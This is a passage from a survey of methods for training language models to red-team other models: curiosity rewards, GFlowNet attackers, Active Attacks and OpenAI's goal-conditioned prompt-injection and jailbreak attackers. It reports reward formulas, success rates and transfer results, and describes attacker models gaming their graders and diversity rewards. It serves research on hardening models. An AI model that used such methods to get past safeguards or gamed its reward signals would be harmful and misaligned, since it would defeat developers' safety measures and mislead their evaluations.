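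The gap was largest in tests on Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, where each method made 120,000 attacks. The team reports about 50,000 distinct attacks that scored above 0.9 for toxicity, compared with around 500 for the baselines. Plain reinforcement learning was also erratic. Four runs against the GPT-3.5 model that differed only in random seed found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 distinct attacks. Two of the runs drew toxic replies with repetitive questions, and the other two wrote varied questions that failed.

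These counts depend on a hate-speech classifier. To check it, the team had GPT-4 label 3,000 replies from each method in the Dolly experiment. The classifier had marked 44.5% of the replies as toxic, but GPT-4 marked only 27.2%. According to the published table of agreements, GPT-4 confirmed 53% of the replies that the classifier had flagged. The team separately gives this figure as 71%, which doesn't follow from the table. Other classifiers' scores correlated closely with the original classifier's, at 0.92 and 0.95, and the team concludes that the attacker had not overfitted to a single classifier. But classifiers trained on similar data can share the same mistakes. The evidence for greater variety is good, but roughly a quarter to a half of the replies counted as toxic may not have been toxic.

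Some of the attacker's successes against Dolly were also specific to that model. The attacker learned to leave sentences unfinished, and Dolly tended to complete them instead of treating them as instructions. This is a flaw in Dolly's training that a better-trained chatbot would be unlikely to have.

### The Llama-2 chat test

None of these targets had much safety training, so the team also attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained extensively to avoid toxic replies. Meta had reported a toxicity rate of 0% on a standard set of prompts. Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts whose replies were toxic according to the classifier Meta had used. They call this success surprising for such a small attacker, and see it as evidence that training on human preferences does not make models safe.

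The published examples do not support that conclusion. Most of the 14 prompts are harmless or garbled questions about pets, children, jobs and sport. In 13 replies, Llama-2 politely objects to the question or its premise, often for an absurd reason. Asked how to tell whether a cat is a good friend, it replied that cats can't be friends with humans because they are not sentient. The classifier rated this reply 99% likely to be toxic. It rated another reply, which denied that college football was a real activity, 51% likely to be toxic.

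Two parts of the set-up probably explain these replies. The team had instructed Llama-2 to explain why whenever a question made no sense. A tiny attacker rewarded for novelty writes many such questions, so Llama-2 was largely following instructions. The classifier was trained on a dataset of subtle hate speech, much of which disparages whole groups of people, and a sentence stating that cats, or children, are incapable of something has a similar form. If this explanation is right, the attacker had found a weakness in the classifier rather than in Llama-2.

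Llama-2's answers were still bad, and a developer might want to know that the model writes nonsense about cats. But these are failures of helpfulness, not jailbreaks. Hong and colleagues show only a few of the 196, so the rest may include worse replies, although authors would probably choose convincing examples.

The team also compared the attacker with people. Sixteen participants, who were authors and colleagues, each spent five minutes trying to provoke Llama-2. None of their 100 attempts drew a reply that scored above 0.5. The team takes this as a sign of the strength of automated attacks, but 100 attempts are too few to show it. If the attacker made 40,000 attempts, as in the earlier chat tests, about 0.5% of them succeeded. At that rate, 100 attempts would all fail about 61% of the time. The participants were also trying to provoke truly toxic replies, which is a different task from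 the one the attacker had solved.

### What later comparisons found

Other groups have since used curiosity-driven red teaming as a baseline for their own methods. They had an incentive to outperform it, but their results are consistent on the main points.

In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on an easy target, the instruction-following GPT-2, and the method worked. The novelty rewards barely lowered the success rate, from 88.5% with plain reinforcement learning to 86.8% with the curious attacker, and they raised the average embedding distance between successful attacks from 0.03 to 0.36. The extra variety also helped defence. When the team trained the target to refuse the attacks each method had found, the curious attacker's attacks made it more robust than those from plain reinforcement learning.

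Zhao and colleagues also found a flaw in the reward for novelty of meaning, which averages an attack's similarity to all past attacks. Suppose an unusual attack has an average similarity of 0.1 to the 40,000 attacks written so far. Writing it another 100 times raises that average only to 0.102. Repeating an outlier late in training therefore barely lowers the reward, and the curious attacker's output did drift in one direction instead of spreading out. The Self-BLEU reward catches exact copies, but not an old idea in new words. Zhao and colleagues compare each attack with only its 16 nearest neighbours, so 16 copies are enough to bring the similarity to 1. Adding this rule to the curious attacker improved every measure of diversity they used.

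With its default weights, the curious attacker's success rate dropped sharply against harder targets, the chat versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3. A likely reason is that the objective adds success and novelty together. When almost every attack fails, R(y) stays close to zero, so nearly all the differences in reward come from novelty. The attacker can then earn a good score by writing varied questions that don't work. Hong and colleagues warn that the weights may need tuning for each target.

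Zhao and colleagues replace the fixed weight on success with a constraint. Their attacker maximises diversity as long as its average toxicity score stays above a chosen threshold. If the score falls below the threshold, the program gradually increases the weight on success, then reduces it once the score recovers. Above the threshold, a more toxic reply brings no extra reward, which removes the incentive DeepMind's reward created. On the GPT-2 target, this method produced more variety than the curious attacker at similar success rates, and its successes held up better when judged by a second classifier that was not used in training.

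But their tests on the Llama models have the same weakness as the earlier Llama-2 test. In the published examples, the classifier gives toxicity scores of 79% and 83% to replies in which the Llama models simply decline to answer. The success rates in those tests are therefore unreliable for all the methods.

In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran the curious attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat using a different judge, Llama Guard, for both the reward and the results. None of the 10,000 attacks they took from the trained attacker succeeded or even scored above 0.2, although the attacks were very varied, with an average embedding distance of 0.85. The result was the same on Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, but the method had moderate success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama Guard is a cautious judge that misses many jailbreaks,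 and an attacker that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from, so these results don't prove that Llama-2 had no weaknesses for the attacker to find. Still, they make it hard to believe that the 196 prompts were real jailbreaks.

Lee and colleagues also tested an attacker trained with plain reinforcement learning, without any reward for novelty. It succeeded with 98% of its attacks on Gemma-2b-it by writing practically the same attack every time. When they sent that text unchanged to ten other models, it worked 91% of the time on Mistral-7B and never on the other nine. A developer using such an attacker would learn about one weakness, which most other models may not share.

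The 2024 attacker's troubles were probably not due only to its small size, because Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, had similar results with a much larger one. At OpenAI, they trained attackers the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. With plain reinforcement learning, attacks succeeded 96% of the time but had a diversity of 0.02, measured by embedding distance. Adding the curiosity rewards raised diversity to 0.08, still well below the 0.24 of an attacker that was only prompted, which almost never succeeded. The average success rate with curiosity rewards was 69%, with a spread of 42 points over three runs, which suggests that at least one run largely failed. Beutel and colleagues also read these attacks and found them "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite the higher diversity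 score.

The score can differ from a reader's judgment because embeddings respond strongly to subject matter. *CoFiBreak* (2026) shows that the harmful intent of a request confounds embedding distance. Two attacks that use the same trick can be far apart because they ask for different things. An attacker that writes from scratch can easily exploit this by changing the subject. *PIPETTE* (2026), which studies prompt injection, reports that its attackers could satisfy diversity terms by rephrasing a few strategies, and that their coverage of unseen attacks levelled off during training. RL-Hammer, another trained attacker, also learned to exploit diversity rewards.

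Researchers still use novelty rewards because they can help an attacker beyond its training conditions. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* describes an attacker that loses reward for resembling a fixed set of reference attacks. The penalty slightly lowered the attacker's success on the kinds of goal it had trained on but raised its success on other kinds. When the team added the same penalty to what had been the best training set-up, training collapsed, and they lacked the resources to investigate why. All these rewards are meant to counteract the narrowing. Tava instead ran experiments to find out what causes it.

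## GFlowNet attackers and Active Attacks

Novelty rewards add terms to the objective, but training still maximizes the total reward. Lee and colleagues, who found that the curious attacker never succeeded against Llama-2, instead trained their attacker as a GFlowNet (generative flow network), a type of model also used to search for new drugs, where researchers need more than one good candidate. A GFlowNet learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. An attack with half the reward of the best one should therefore appear half as often, rather than disappear.

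### Three attacks with rewards 5, 4 and 1

Suppose only three attacks exist. Attack A earns a reward of 5, B earns 4 and C earns 1. An attacker that maximises its average reward ends up writing A every time and earns 5. A GFlowNet writes A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%, for an average of 4.2. The average reward is lower, but the developer learns about two more weaknesses.

Ordinary reinforcement learning drops B, even though B is nearly as good as A, because it compares each attack's reward with the current average. Suppose the attacker writes A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. The average reward is then 4.4. B's reward is below that, so each update makes B rarer.

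Training can make some attacks more likely than others that are equally good, because it keeps reinforcing the ones the model already samples most. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) propose dividing each reward by how often the outcome occurs, which would restore the 50, 40 and 10% split. They tested this on grid, reasoning and chemistry tasks, not on attacks. To use it for attacks, a developer would first have to decide which texts count as the same outcome.

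### The reward and the training loss

Lee and colleagues multiply a score for harmfulness by a score for natural wording:

R(x) = exp((average of log s) / β) × π₀(x)^(1/γ)

Here s is the judge's probability that the target's reply is harmful, and the average covers five replies to the same attack. π₀(x) is the probability the starting model assigns to the attack text. The team set β to 0.1 and γ to 1.

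Dividing the logarithm by 0.1 raises the judge's score to the tenth power. A score of 0.9 then contributes about 0.35 to the reward, while a score of 0.5 contributes only about 0.001. So a GFlowNet can still write the best attacks far more often than weaker ones. If the rewards of A, B and C were raised to the tenth power, it would write A 90% of the time and C almost never.

This target distribution has the same form as the optimum of ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, π₀(x) × exp(reward/β). The GFlowNet attacker therefore differs from earlier attackers that used such a penalty mainly in how it is trained toward that distribution.

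The training loss is called trajectory balance, and Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, introduced it for GFlowNets in general:

(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks, so the loss is zero when π(x) = R(x)/Z. Whitammer and colleagues proved that a model that fully minimises this loss samples each attack in exact proportion to its reward.

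In the example, Z is 10. If the attacker writes A 70% of the time, 1.4 times its proper share of 50%, training makes A rarer even though it has the highest reward. B, at 20%, is at half its proper share of 40%, so training makes it more common. Ordinary reinforcement learning would make A more common and B rarer.

The rewards of every possible text can't be added up, so the program learns an estimate of Z along with the attacker's weights. The loss also works on any text, including attacks from much earlier in training. About half of the training examples come from a replay buffer, which stores past attacks with their rewards. This lets the attacker keep learning from a rare successful attack long after first writing it.

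### Why the method needs a second stage

The attacker was a GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which the team first fine-tuned on 3,003 harmful prompts. Like DeepMind's attacker, it wrote attacks from scratch. GFlowNet training alone produced varied, successful attacks against models with little safety training, but its attacks succeeded only 12% of the time against the safety-trained Gemma-2b-it.

Lee and colleagues suspect that successes on such targets are too rare to guide training. They also found the two parts of the reward hard to balance. They compare three grammatical attacks that the judge rated almost equally harmful. The starting model gave one a log probability of −26, and the others −83 and −88. With γ at 1, the attacker should write the first about 10^25 times as often as either of the others. Sampling in proportion to this reward therefore preserves variety only among texts that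 the starting model gives similar probabilities. Lowering β gives harmfulness more weight, but brings back the risk of gibberish that the judge wrongly rates as harmful.

To solve this, the team saved every attack from GFlowNet training that scored above 0.7 for harmfulness and had a log probability above −100. They then fine-tuned the model from before GFlowNet training to imitate the saved attacks, giving each one equal weight. This raised success on Gemma-2b-it from 12% to 85% and made the results much less sensitive to β. In a run against Llama-2, the fine-tuning took about two hours, after nearly 42 hours of GFlowNet training.

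The finished attacker imitates the successful attacks that the GFlowNet collected, so it no longer samples in proportion to reward. The method used to collect those attacks matters. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the GFlowNet found 9,021 attacks that passed the filter, while the curious attacker found none, which left no examples to train on.

### Success, variety and transfer

Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two-stage attacker succeeded 81% of the time, with an average embedding distance of 0.83. Replacing GPT-2 with the larger Llama-3.2-1B raised success to 93% without reducing variety.

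Llama Guard was the judge in these tests. GFlowNet attackers are no less vulnerable to a bad judge than the earlier attackers were. When the team trained an attacker against Llama-2 with a hate-speech classifier as the judge, the attacker learned to write prompts that Llama-2 refused. In the published examples, the classifier scored these refusals between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard scored them at most 0.02.

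The team tested transfer by sending attacks written for Gemma-2b-it, unchanged, to ten other models. The attacks succeeded between 62% and 77% of the time on other Gemma models, 67% on Mistral-7B and Starling-7B, and 52% on Llama-3-70B. The rates were between 23% and 30% on Llama-3-8B and three sizes of Llama-2. Attacks written for Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded 65% of the time on GPT-4o.

The attacker can also be adapted to a new target without another long GFlowNet run. The team sent the saved attacks to the new target, kept those that worked and repeated only the second stage. This improved the attacker's success on the five models they tried.

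Later groups have had mixed results with the method. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) used newer models and wrote attacks in English and Turkish. Imitating existing harmful prompts gave a success rate of 8%, and adding both stages raised it to 79%, with slightly more variety. The Turkish attacks were less varied than the English ones. They worked better on the training target, Gemma3-4b, but lost much of their effectiveness on Gemma3-12b, while the English attacks did not. Ozcam and colleagues attribute the loss to the lack of variety, but the larger model may have been better at refusing requests in Turkish.

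*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports a much narrower attacker. Its GFlowNet baseline succeeded with 94% of 1,024 attacks, but the successful attacks formed only about 18 clusters when grouped by embedding. This is not quite a test of the original method, because the paper doesn't mention a second stage for the baseline, which also seems to have trained for about 400 steps, compared with 5,000 in the original.

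Kwon and colleagues blame the collapse mainly on errors in the estimate of Z and on noisy rewards. Their alternative loss compares two attacks at a time:

(log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂)))²

Z cancels out, so the program doesn't have to estimate it. In the earlier example, A should be 1.25 times as common as B but is 3.5 times as common, and this mismatch is enough to correct both. The team also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference may be noise. They reject an attack only if its seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average, instead of multiplying the reward by π₀(x). With all three changes, the attacker wrote 134 distinct attacks at a success rate of 93%.

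Their breakdown suggests that the wording term hurt results more than Z did. Replacing that term while keeping the original loss raised the count from 14 distinct attacks to 67. Switching to the pairwise loss then raised it to 108, and ignoring close pairs raised it to 121. With the old wording term, the pairwise loss raised the count only from 14 to 20. This fits the earlier illustration, in which small differences in natural wording overwhelmed everything else. Some limit on wording is still necessary, because without one the attacker drifted into gibberish and found no successful attacks.

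### Training the target to refuse the attacks

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the attacks were useful for defence. For each method, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma-2b-it to refuse 1,024 of that method's attacks. Training on the two-stage attacker's output cut that attacker's success rate from 85% to 3.75%. Against the copies trained on other methods' attacks, it still succeeded between 81% and 92% of the time. Several of those methods had found few working attacks on Gemma, or only one, so the test can't distinguish the benefit of training on varied attacks from the benefit of training on successful ones.

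The attacker did not learn anything new after the target changed. Someone could train another attacker against the hardened model, and the developer would learn from that attacker's successes what the first one had missed.

### Active Attacks

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, make this part of training. Their method, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2026, repeats four steps:

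1. A GFlowNet attacker trains against the target for 1,000 steps, and the program saves the attacks that work.
2. The target writes a refusal to each saved attack, under an instruction to refuse, and then trains on these refusals.
3. The program resets the attacker to its starting weights and empties the replay buffer, but keeps the collection of saved attacks.
4. The reset attacker starts training against the hardened target.

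After 5,000 steps in total, the team fine-tunes a fresh attacker on the whole collection, as in the second stage of the earlier method.

Suppose the hardened target refuses A and B almost every time, so that their rewards fall to 0.1, while C still earns 1. A GFlowNet would then write C 83% of the time instead of 10%. An attacker that only maximises reward would also have to move to C. Yun and colleagues report that their method also improves plain reinforcement learning and the curious attacker. The reset helps because an attacker specialised in A may be slow to try anything else.

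Active Attacks encourages novelty by training the target to refuse earlier attacks, rather than by rewarding unusual wording or embeddings. If the target has learned to refuse the idea behind an attack, rewording the attack gets no reward. The target learns only between rounds, whereas in self-play the attacker and defender learn together.

Yun and colleagues found that attacks could score well on embedding distance yet lack variety. The ordinary GFlowNet scored fairly well, but their examples of its attacks are all about finding out where someone lives. They sorted attacks into the 11 hazard categories of Llama Guard 2, plus one for harmless prompts, and measured "categorical distance", which amounts to the chance that two randomly chosen attacks fall into different categories. The ordinary GFlowNet and the curious attacker did poorly on this measure. Active Attacks did well, and its examples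 cover 6 of the 11 hazard categories.

### Cross-attack tests

A cross-attack test hardens a target against one attacker and then exposes it to another. If attacker X succeeds against a target hardened with Y's attacks, but Y fails against one hardened with X's, X has probably covered more of the target's weaknesses. The team ran this test on four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each attacker had the same number of queries during training, and the ordinary GFlowNet included its second stage. The table gives average success rates over the four targets, with three runs for each.

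| Attacks used to harden the target | Success of GFlowNet attacks | Success of Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 89% |
| Curious attacker's | 39% | 49% |
| GFlowNet's | 2.1% | 28% |
| Active Attacks' | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Active Attacks was slightly less successful than the GFlowNet on the original targets, but much better at getting past the other method's defence. This is good evidence that Active Attacks found weaknesses the GFlowNet had missed.

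The abstract of *Active Attacks* gives a more dramatic figure, an improvement in cross-attack success from 0.07% to 31.28%, or more than 400 times. Both numbers come from one target, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the Active Attacks defence, and Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the GFlowNet defence. The 0.07% is equivalent to about two successes in 3,072 attacks, so one more or fewer would change the ratio greatly. The 31.28% varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. The ratio of the four-target averages is about 120.

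Stable-GFlowNet showed a similar imbalance against its own GFlowNet baseline, with 22.5% success in one direction and 0.03% in the other. The paper does not directly compare it with Active Attacks.

Yun and colleagues also used 1,024 of these attacks, found against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to harden nine other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The hardened models resisted between 97% and 99% of attacks from six methods. One of the six was Active Attacks itself, which favours its defence in the average, but protection from the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks was much less consistent, ranging from 56% to 99.7%.

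### Added cost and limits

The extra safety training adds little training time because it needs no new attacks or judge's scores and each phase is short. On one target, it added 1 hour and 18 minutes to a GFlowNet run of 22 hours and 34 minutes, an increase of 5.8%.

The tests covered only short exchanges, with attacks of at most 20 tokens and replies from the target of at most 30. Llama Guard 2, the judge in nearly all the experiments, therefore scored only the opening of an answer, which can show that a model has started to comply but rarely how much harmful detail it would give. The limit on attack length also ruled out the longer role-play and gradual persuasion that people use in jailbreaks.

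Some of the saved attacks are harmless requests. The published examples include questions about how doctors treat tetanus and what Spain's laws against assault are, both of which the judge placed in its category for specialised advice. Training a target to refuse such questions makes it less useful. The team found little change on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, but these tests don't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests.

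The final target resisted more than 99% of the attacks it was tested with, but it may still have many weaknesses. Those attacks came from attackers that had already finished training, and the team did not train a new attacker against the final target. The collection of attacks had kept getting more varied until about the fifth round, as each reset attacker found new ways past a target that had just learned to refuse the earlier attacks.

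## OpenAI's 2024 attacker, trained on generated goals and rewards

GFlowNet attackers, like DeepMind's, choose both what to ask for and how to ask for it. Beutel and colleagues separated these two tasks. A language model first writes thousands of different goals, and reinforcement learning then trains an attacker to achieve whichever goal it receives.

OpenAI announced the work in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) as a way to make attacks more varied while keeping them successful. The method separates generating goals from training the attacker. The goals only need to be varied, because the training is supposed to make the attacks succeed.

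Generated goals also make it possible to train attackers for tasks that have no general judge. For example, a toxicity classifier can't detect whether a web page has caused a model to add an unwanted link to its answer. If each goal comes with its own test of success, the program can use that test to reward the attacker.

### Turning a goal into a grading question

Each goal consists of an instruction and a criterion for judging the reply. In the paper's harmless example, the instruction is to persuade the user to do daily exercise, and the criterion is that the reply "urges daily exercise". The program puts the instruction into the attacker's prompt, along with an example attack that directly asks for that behavior. It turns the criterion into a yes-or-no question for a grader model, "Does this text urge daily exercise?" The grade is the probability that the grader assigns to "yes".

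OpenAI calls this kind of grading a rule-based reward. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used it to train refusals, with statements such as "the reply contains a short apology". They observed that language models judge narrow statements like this more accurately than they apply a long policy. Accuracy rose with the grader's size, from 44% for the smallest of four models to 94% for the largest. They also tuned the grader's instructions by hand, using 518 replies they had labelled themselves. Beutel and colleagues generate thousands of questions automatically, too many to tune by hand, so some of the questions may be poor tests of their goals.

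For prompt injection, GPT-4 Turbo read a few sample goals and wrote 200 more at a time. For jailbreaks, a language model labelled each attempt in a public Anthropic dataset of people's attempts to get harmful replies, giving it a goal and a criterion. The model was instructed to name the particular offence in the criterion instead of crime in general. With a broad criterion, one attack could count as a success for many goals.

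### Four terms, multiplied

The attacker's reward is a product:

reward = success × closeness to the example × novelty × brevity

For prompt injection, success is just the goal-specific grade. For jailbreaks, it is the average of two scores:

success = 0.5 × goal-specific grade + 0.5 × moderation score

The moderation score comes from an OpenAI classifier. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes this classifier, which was designed to detect sexual and hateful content, violence, self-harm, harassment and other undesired material. The 2024 team wanted each attack to achieve its own goal and also break a general policy.

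The closeness term rewards the attacker for staying near the example in its prompt. Each goal has a different example, so a single attack reused for every goal can't be close to all the examples. The program takes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the attack and the example, and passes it through an S-shaped curve centred on 0.75. An exact copy of the example scores 0.92, and an attack with a similarity of 0.65 scores 0.27. Copying the example still gives a low total reward, because the examples rarely work and the success term is then close to zero.

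The brevity term leaves the reward unchanged for attacks up to a set length and halves it for those at least twice that long. Without it, the attacker could look more original by adding arbitrary text. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues later saw their own attacker do this (*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, 2025).

Beutel and colleagues found that multiplying the reward terms worked best, because the attacker can't make up for a low score on one term with high scores on the others. If a new attack scores 0.9 for success and 0.9 for novelty, with the other terms at 1, its reward is 0.81. Repeating an old success, with a novelty of 0.1, gets 0.09, and a highly novel failure, with a success of 0.02, gets about 0.02. The curious attacker's objective adds its terms, so it would have given the novel failure a high reward.

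### Five attacks on the same goal

Beutel and colleagues noticed that their attacker reused the same tactic for different goals, putting one harmful request after another into the same satirical format. They therefore had it attack each goal five times in a row in training and ten in testing.

After each attack, the attacker receives a short message with the result. An attack counts as a success if its reward is above 0.1, which is a low bar. The message also includes a request for a different attack, and a warning if the last one was too similar to earlier ones. The attacker can see the earlier attacks and messages when it writes its next attempt. PAIR's attacker also sees its own history, but it stops after a success, while this one goes on to look for another.

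The closeness term applies only to the first attack on a goal, and the novelty term only to later ones. Training credits each attack only with its own reward, not with the rewards of later attacks, so the attacker isn't rewarded for using an early attempt as a probe. The team did this to keep the experiment simple and suggested planning across attempts as future work.

Novelty depends on the most similar earlier attack in the sequence. With an average, one more copy of an unusual attack would hardly change the score. The program then compares each result with the rest of the training batch. If the batch's standard deviation is 0.1, an attack that is 0.1 more novel than average scores 0.92, and one that is 0.1 less novel scores 0.08. The attacker therefore scores higher by being more original than its current average, however low that average is.

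### Removing the goal from the comparison

Attacks on the same goal share a subject, which makes their embeddings similar whatever tactics they use. Beutel and colleagues try to subtract the subject. They take the embeddings of all the example attacks in the batch, which mainly express the goals, and work out the set of directions that these embeddings cover. They then remove from each new attack whatever lies along those directions:

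style(x) = φ(x) − Pφ(x)

Here φ(x) is the attack's embedding and P is the projection onto the goal directions, which the program computes by QR decomposition. Novelty is one minus the highest cosine similarity between style(x) and the style of any earlier attack in the sequence.

If embeddings had only three numbers, and the first represented the goal, two attacks on the same goal might have the embeddings (0.9, 0.44, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.44). Their similarity is 0.81, so the second attack would have a novelty of only 0.19. Without the first number, their similarity is 0 and the novelty is 1.

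The projection should also stop the attacker from earning a novelty reward by switching to another goal in the batch, because that change lies along the directions the program removes. Switching to a subject that none of the examples cover would still earn the reward. The examples also have their own style, and the projection must remove some of it along with the goals. It leaves the part of an attack that the examples don't express, which probably includes the attack's tactics but can include many other things.

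### Results for prompt injection

All the experiments targeted GPT-4 Turbo. The attackers started from a model that could follow instructions but had no safety training, since a safety-trained model might refuse to write attacks.

For the prompt injection tests, the team planted attacks in material that the target model read while answering an ordinary request. Each attack tried to make the target do something the user hadn't asked for, such as include a link, an image or a certain phrase, or write in an unusual style. Beutel and colleagues believed theirs was the first automated method for such attacks. They trained the attacker on 4,664 examples in which the attack sat in a web page. They then tested it against the same target on 1,102 examples with new goals, in which the attack sat in the output of a software function.

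The table gives averages over the ten attacks on each goal and, for the trained attackers, the spread over three training runs. "Single-step" means training with the success and closeness terms but without the sequence of attacks. Diversity is the average embedding distance, and style diversity is the same measure after removing the goal.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
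|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example | 2% | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Single-step | 32% ± 10 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 |
| Multi-step, ordinary novelty | 42% ± 4 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 |
| Multi-step, style novelty | 35% ± 3 | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |

Training greatly raised the success rate and barely reduced overall diversity. This is the best evidence for dividing the work, because the goal-specific grade was the only measure of success and the attacker couldn't earn it by achieving a different goal. However, the same kind of grader supplied both the reward and the test results, so any weakness in it would inflate both.

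The case for multi-step training is weaker here. Beutel and colleagues report that attacks became more varied from one step to the next, while the other attackers' did not, even though their prompts also asked for something new. But averaged over all ten attacks, the multi-step attackers were no more diverse than the single-step one. The style reward raised style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62 and lowered success from 42% to 35%. The size of this tradeoff is uncertain because there were only three runs each and one of the diversity figures had a spread of 0.14.

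In the published examples, the single-step attacker mostly repeats itself. The style-trained attacker changes its wording between the first attack and the tenth, but its tenth attacks on different goals have similar structures and differ mainly in a chatty remark. Such a remark can change an attack's embedding without changing its tactic.

### Results for jailbreaks

The jailbreak tests used 5,000 goals for training and 654 for testing. An attack succeeded if the moderation classifier scored the reply above 0.5 in any category. Because this classifier works for every goal, the team could also test plain reinforcement learning and the curiosity rewards. They also graded the replies with the goal-specific questions, and the third column gives the share that achieved the assigned goal.

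| Attacker | Success by moderation score | Success on the assigned goal | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example | 1% | not reported | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% ± 5 | 0% | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% ± 42 | 1% | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Single-step | 89% ± 5 | 15% | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Multi-step, ordinary novelty | 86% ± 9 | 3% | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
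| Multi-step, style novelty | 79% ± 13 | 3% | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |

Judged by the moderation score, the full method produced far more diverse attacks than plain reinforcement learning with a fairly small loss of success, 17 percentage points. In an earlier abstract for the NeurIPS conference, Beutel and colleagues called the loss of effectiveness from multi-step training "marginal". The loss compared with the single-step attacker was three to ten points, which is within the variation between runs. When the team counted only the best of the ten attacks on each goal, plain reinforcement learning and the multi-step attackers all reached 100% success.

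The multi-step attackers drew flagged replies around 80% of the time, but only about 3% of replies did what the assigned goal called for. By that measure, most of the attacks had strayed from their assigned goals.

Beutel and colleagues report that the attacker had difficulty satisfying both success scores and often pursued only the moderation score. Averaging the two scores allows this. An attack that ignores its goal but is certain to draw a flagged reply scores 0 and 1, which averages to 0.5, while an attack that scores 0.4 on both averages only 0.4. Multiplying the four main terms keeps the attacker from trading one for another, but within the success term it can still ignore the goal and get half the points. The team notes that they could have multiplied the two scores instead. An attack that ignored its goal would then have scored 0, but an attacker that rarely achieves its goal would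 have received almost no reward to learn from.

Multi-step training seems to have made the drift worse, since the single-step attacker achieved its goal five times as often. This is probably because only the first attack in each sequence has to stay close to its example. After that, only the goal-specific grade keeps the attacker on its goal, while the novelty term rewards it for writing something different from its earlier attacks.

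The published examples, which cover one goal about violence and one about stirring up conflict, fit this explanation. The multi-step attackers' first attacks are requests about unrelated crimes that include a few words from the goal, but by the tenth attack even those words are gone.

The team also ran an ablation to separate the effects of the closeness term and the goal-specific grade. The grade alone added little variety, and the attacker behaved much like one trained with plain reinforcement learning. The closeness term increased variety considerably. So for jailbreaks, most of the variety gained in single-step training appears to have come from the generated examples rather than the generated grading questions. This evidence is thin because the team ran each version only once and the method's results vary a lot between runs.

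### What the diversity figures compare

During training, the novelty term compares an attack with earlier attacks on the same goal. The diversity figures from testing compare attacks made at the same step on different goals. An attacker could therefore earn the full novelty reward by learning one series of tactics and repeating it in the same order for every goal, yet still score low on diversity in the tests. Something like this seems to have happened to the attacker trained with the ordinary novelty reward. In the published jailbreak examples, its tenth attacks on the two goals are nearly the same question.

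The prompted attacker has the highest diversity score in both tables, but that score comes from variety in the goals. In the published examples, it often writes exactly the same attack at the first and tenth steps.

Even with those very different goals, the prompted attacker's average distance was only 0.24, which suggests that the embedding model places most attacks close together. The multi-step attackers' 0.14 or 0.15 is more than half of what varied goals alone can produce. These distances aren't comparable to the 0.83 that Lee and colleagues reported for their GFlowNet attacker, because embedding models differ in how far apart they place texts.

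Beutel and colleagues concede that there is no agreed way to measure diversity. In the jailbreak tests, each of their two novelty rewards did better on the measure it rewarded, which they take as a sign that the method works as intended. The choice of measure therefore partly determines which attacker looks best. They have no measure for the variety of goals the attacks actually pursue, and use success on the assigned goal as a partial substitute.

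Later researchers have tried other ways to isolate tactics. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) describes a simpler method, which subtracts the embedding of the attacker's starting prompt and compares the changes that remain. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue that distances between embeddings may miss meaningful differences in strategy. They sort attacks by named style and type of harm, and reward the attacker for producing the requested combination. Labels are easier to interpret than a projection, but they only cover styles that someone has already listed.

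Beutel and colleagues also warn that their results vary considerably between runs and depend on how they shape the reward. Such variation is common when attackers are trained by reinforcement learning, and *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for these attackers, was created partly because small implementation details can change the outcome. Like earlier attackers, Beutel and colleagues' attacker could also earn its reward by fooling the grader. They saw anecdotal signs that narrower grading questions reduce this problem, but call it unsolved.

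The paper proposes using the attacks to train safer models but doesn't test this, so it has no results to compare with the cross-attack results for Active Attacks. *GPT-Red*, a later OpenAI paper (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), places the 2024 attacker among earlier methods that either only prompted their attackers or trained them on narrow goals in few environments.

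## R2J, Jailbreak-R1 and Auto-RT, which learn to rewrite a given request

In the jailbreak tests, OpenAI's 2024 attacker usually drifted from its assigned goal. Three systems from 2025 learn to reword a given harmful request, so a program can compare each attack with the original request. R2J learns by imitation alone, Jailbreak-R1 adds reinforcement learning, and Auto-RT trains a model to write general strategies for rewording.

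### R2J: imitating the best rewrites

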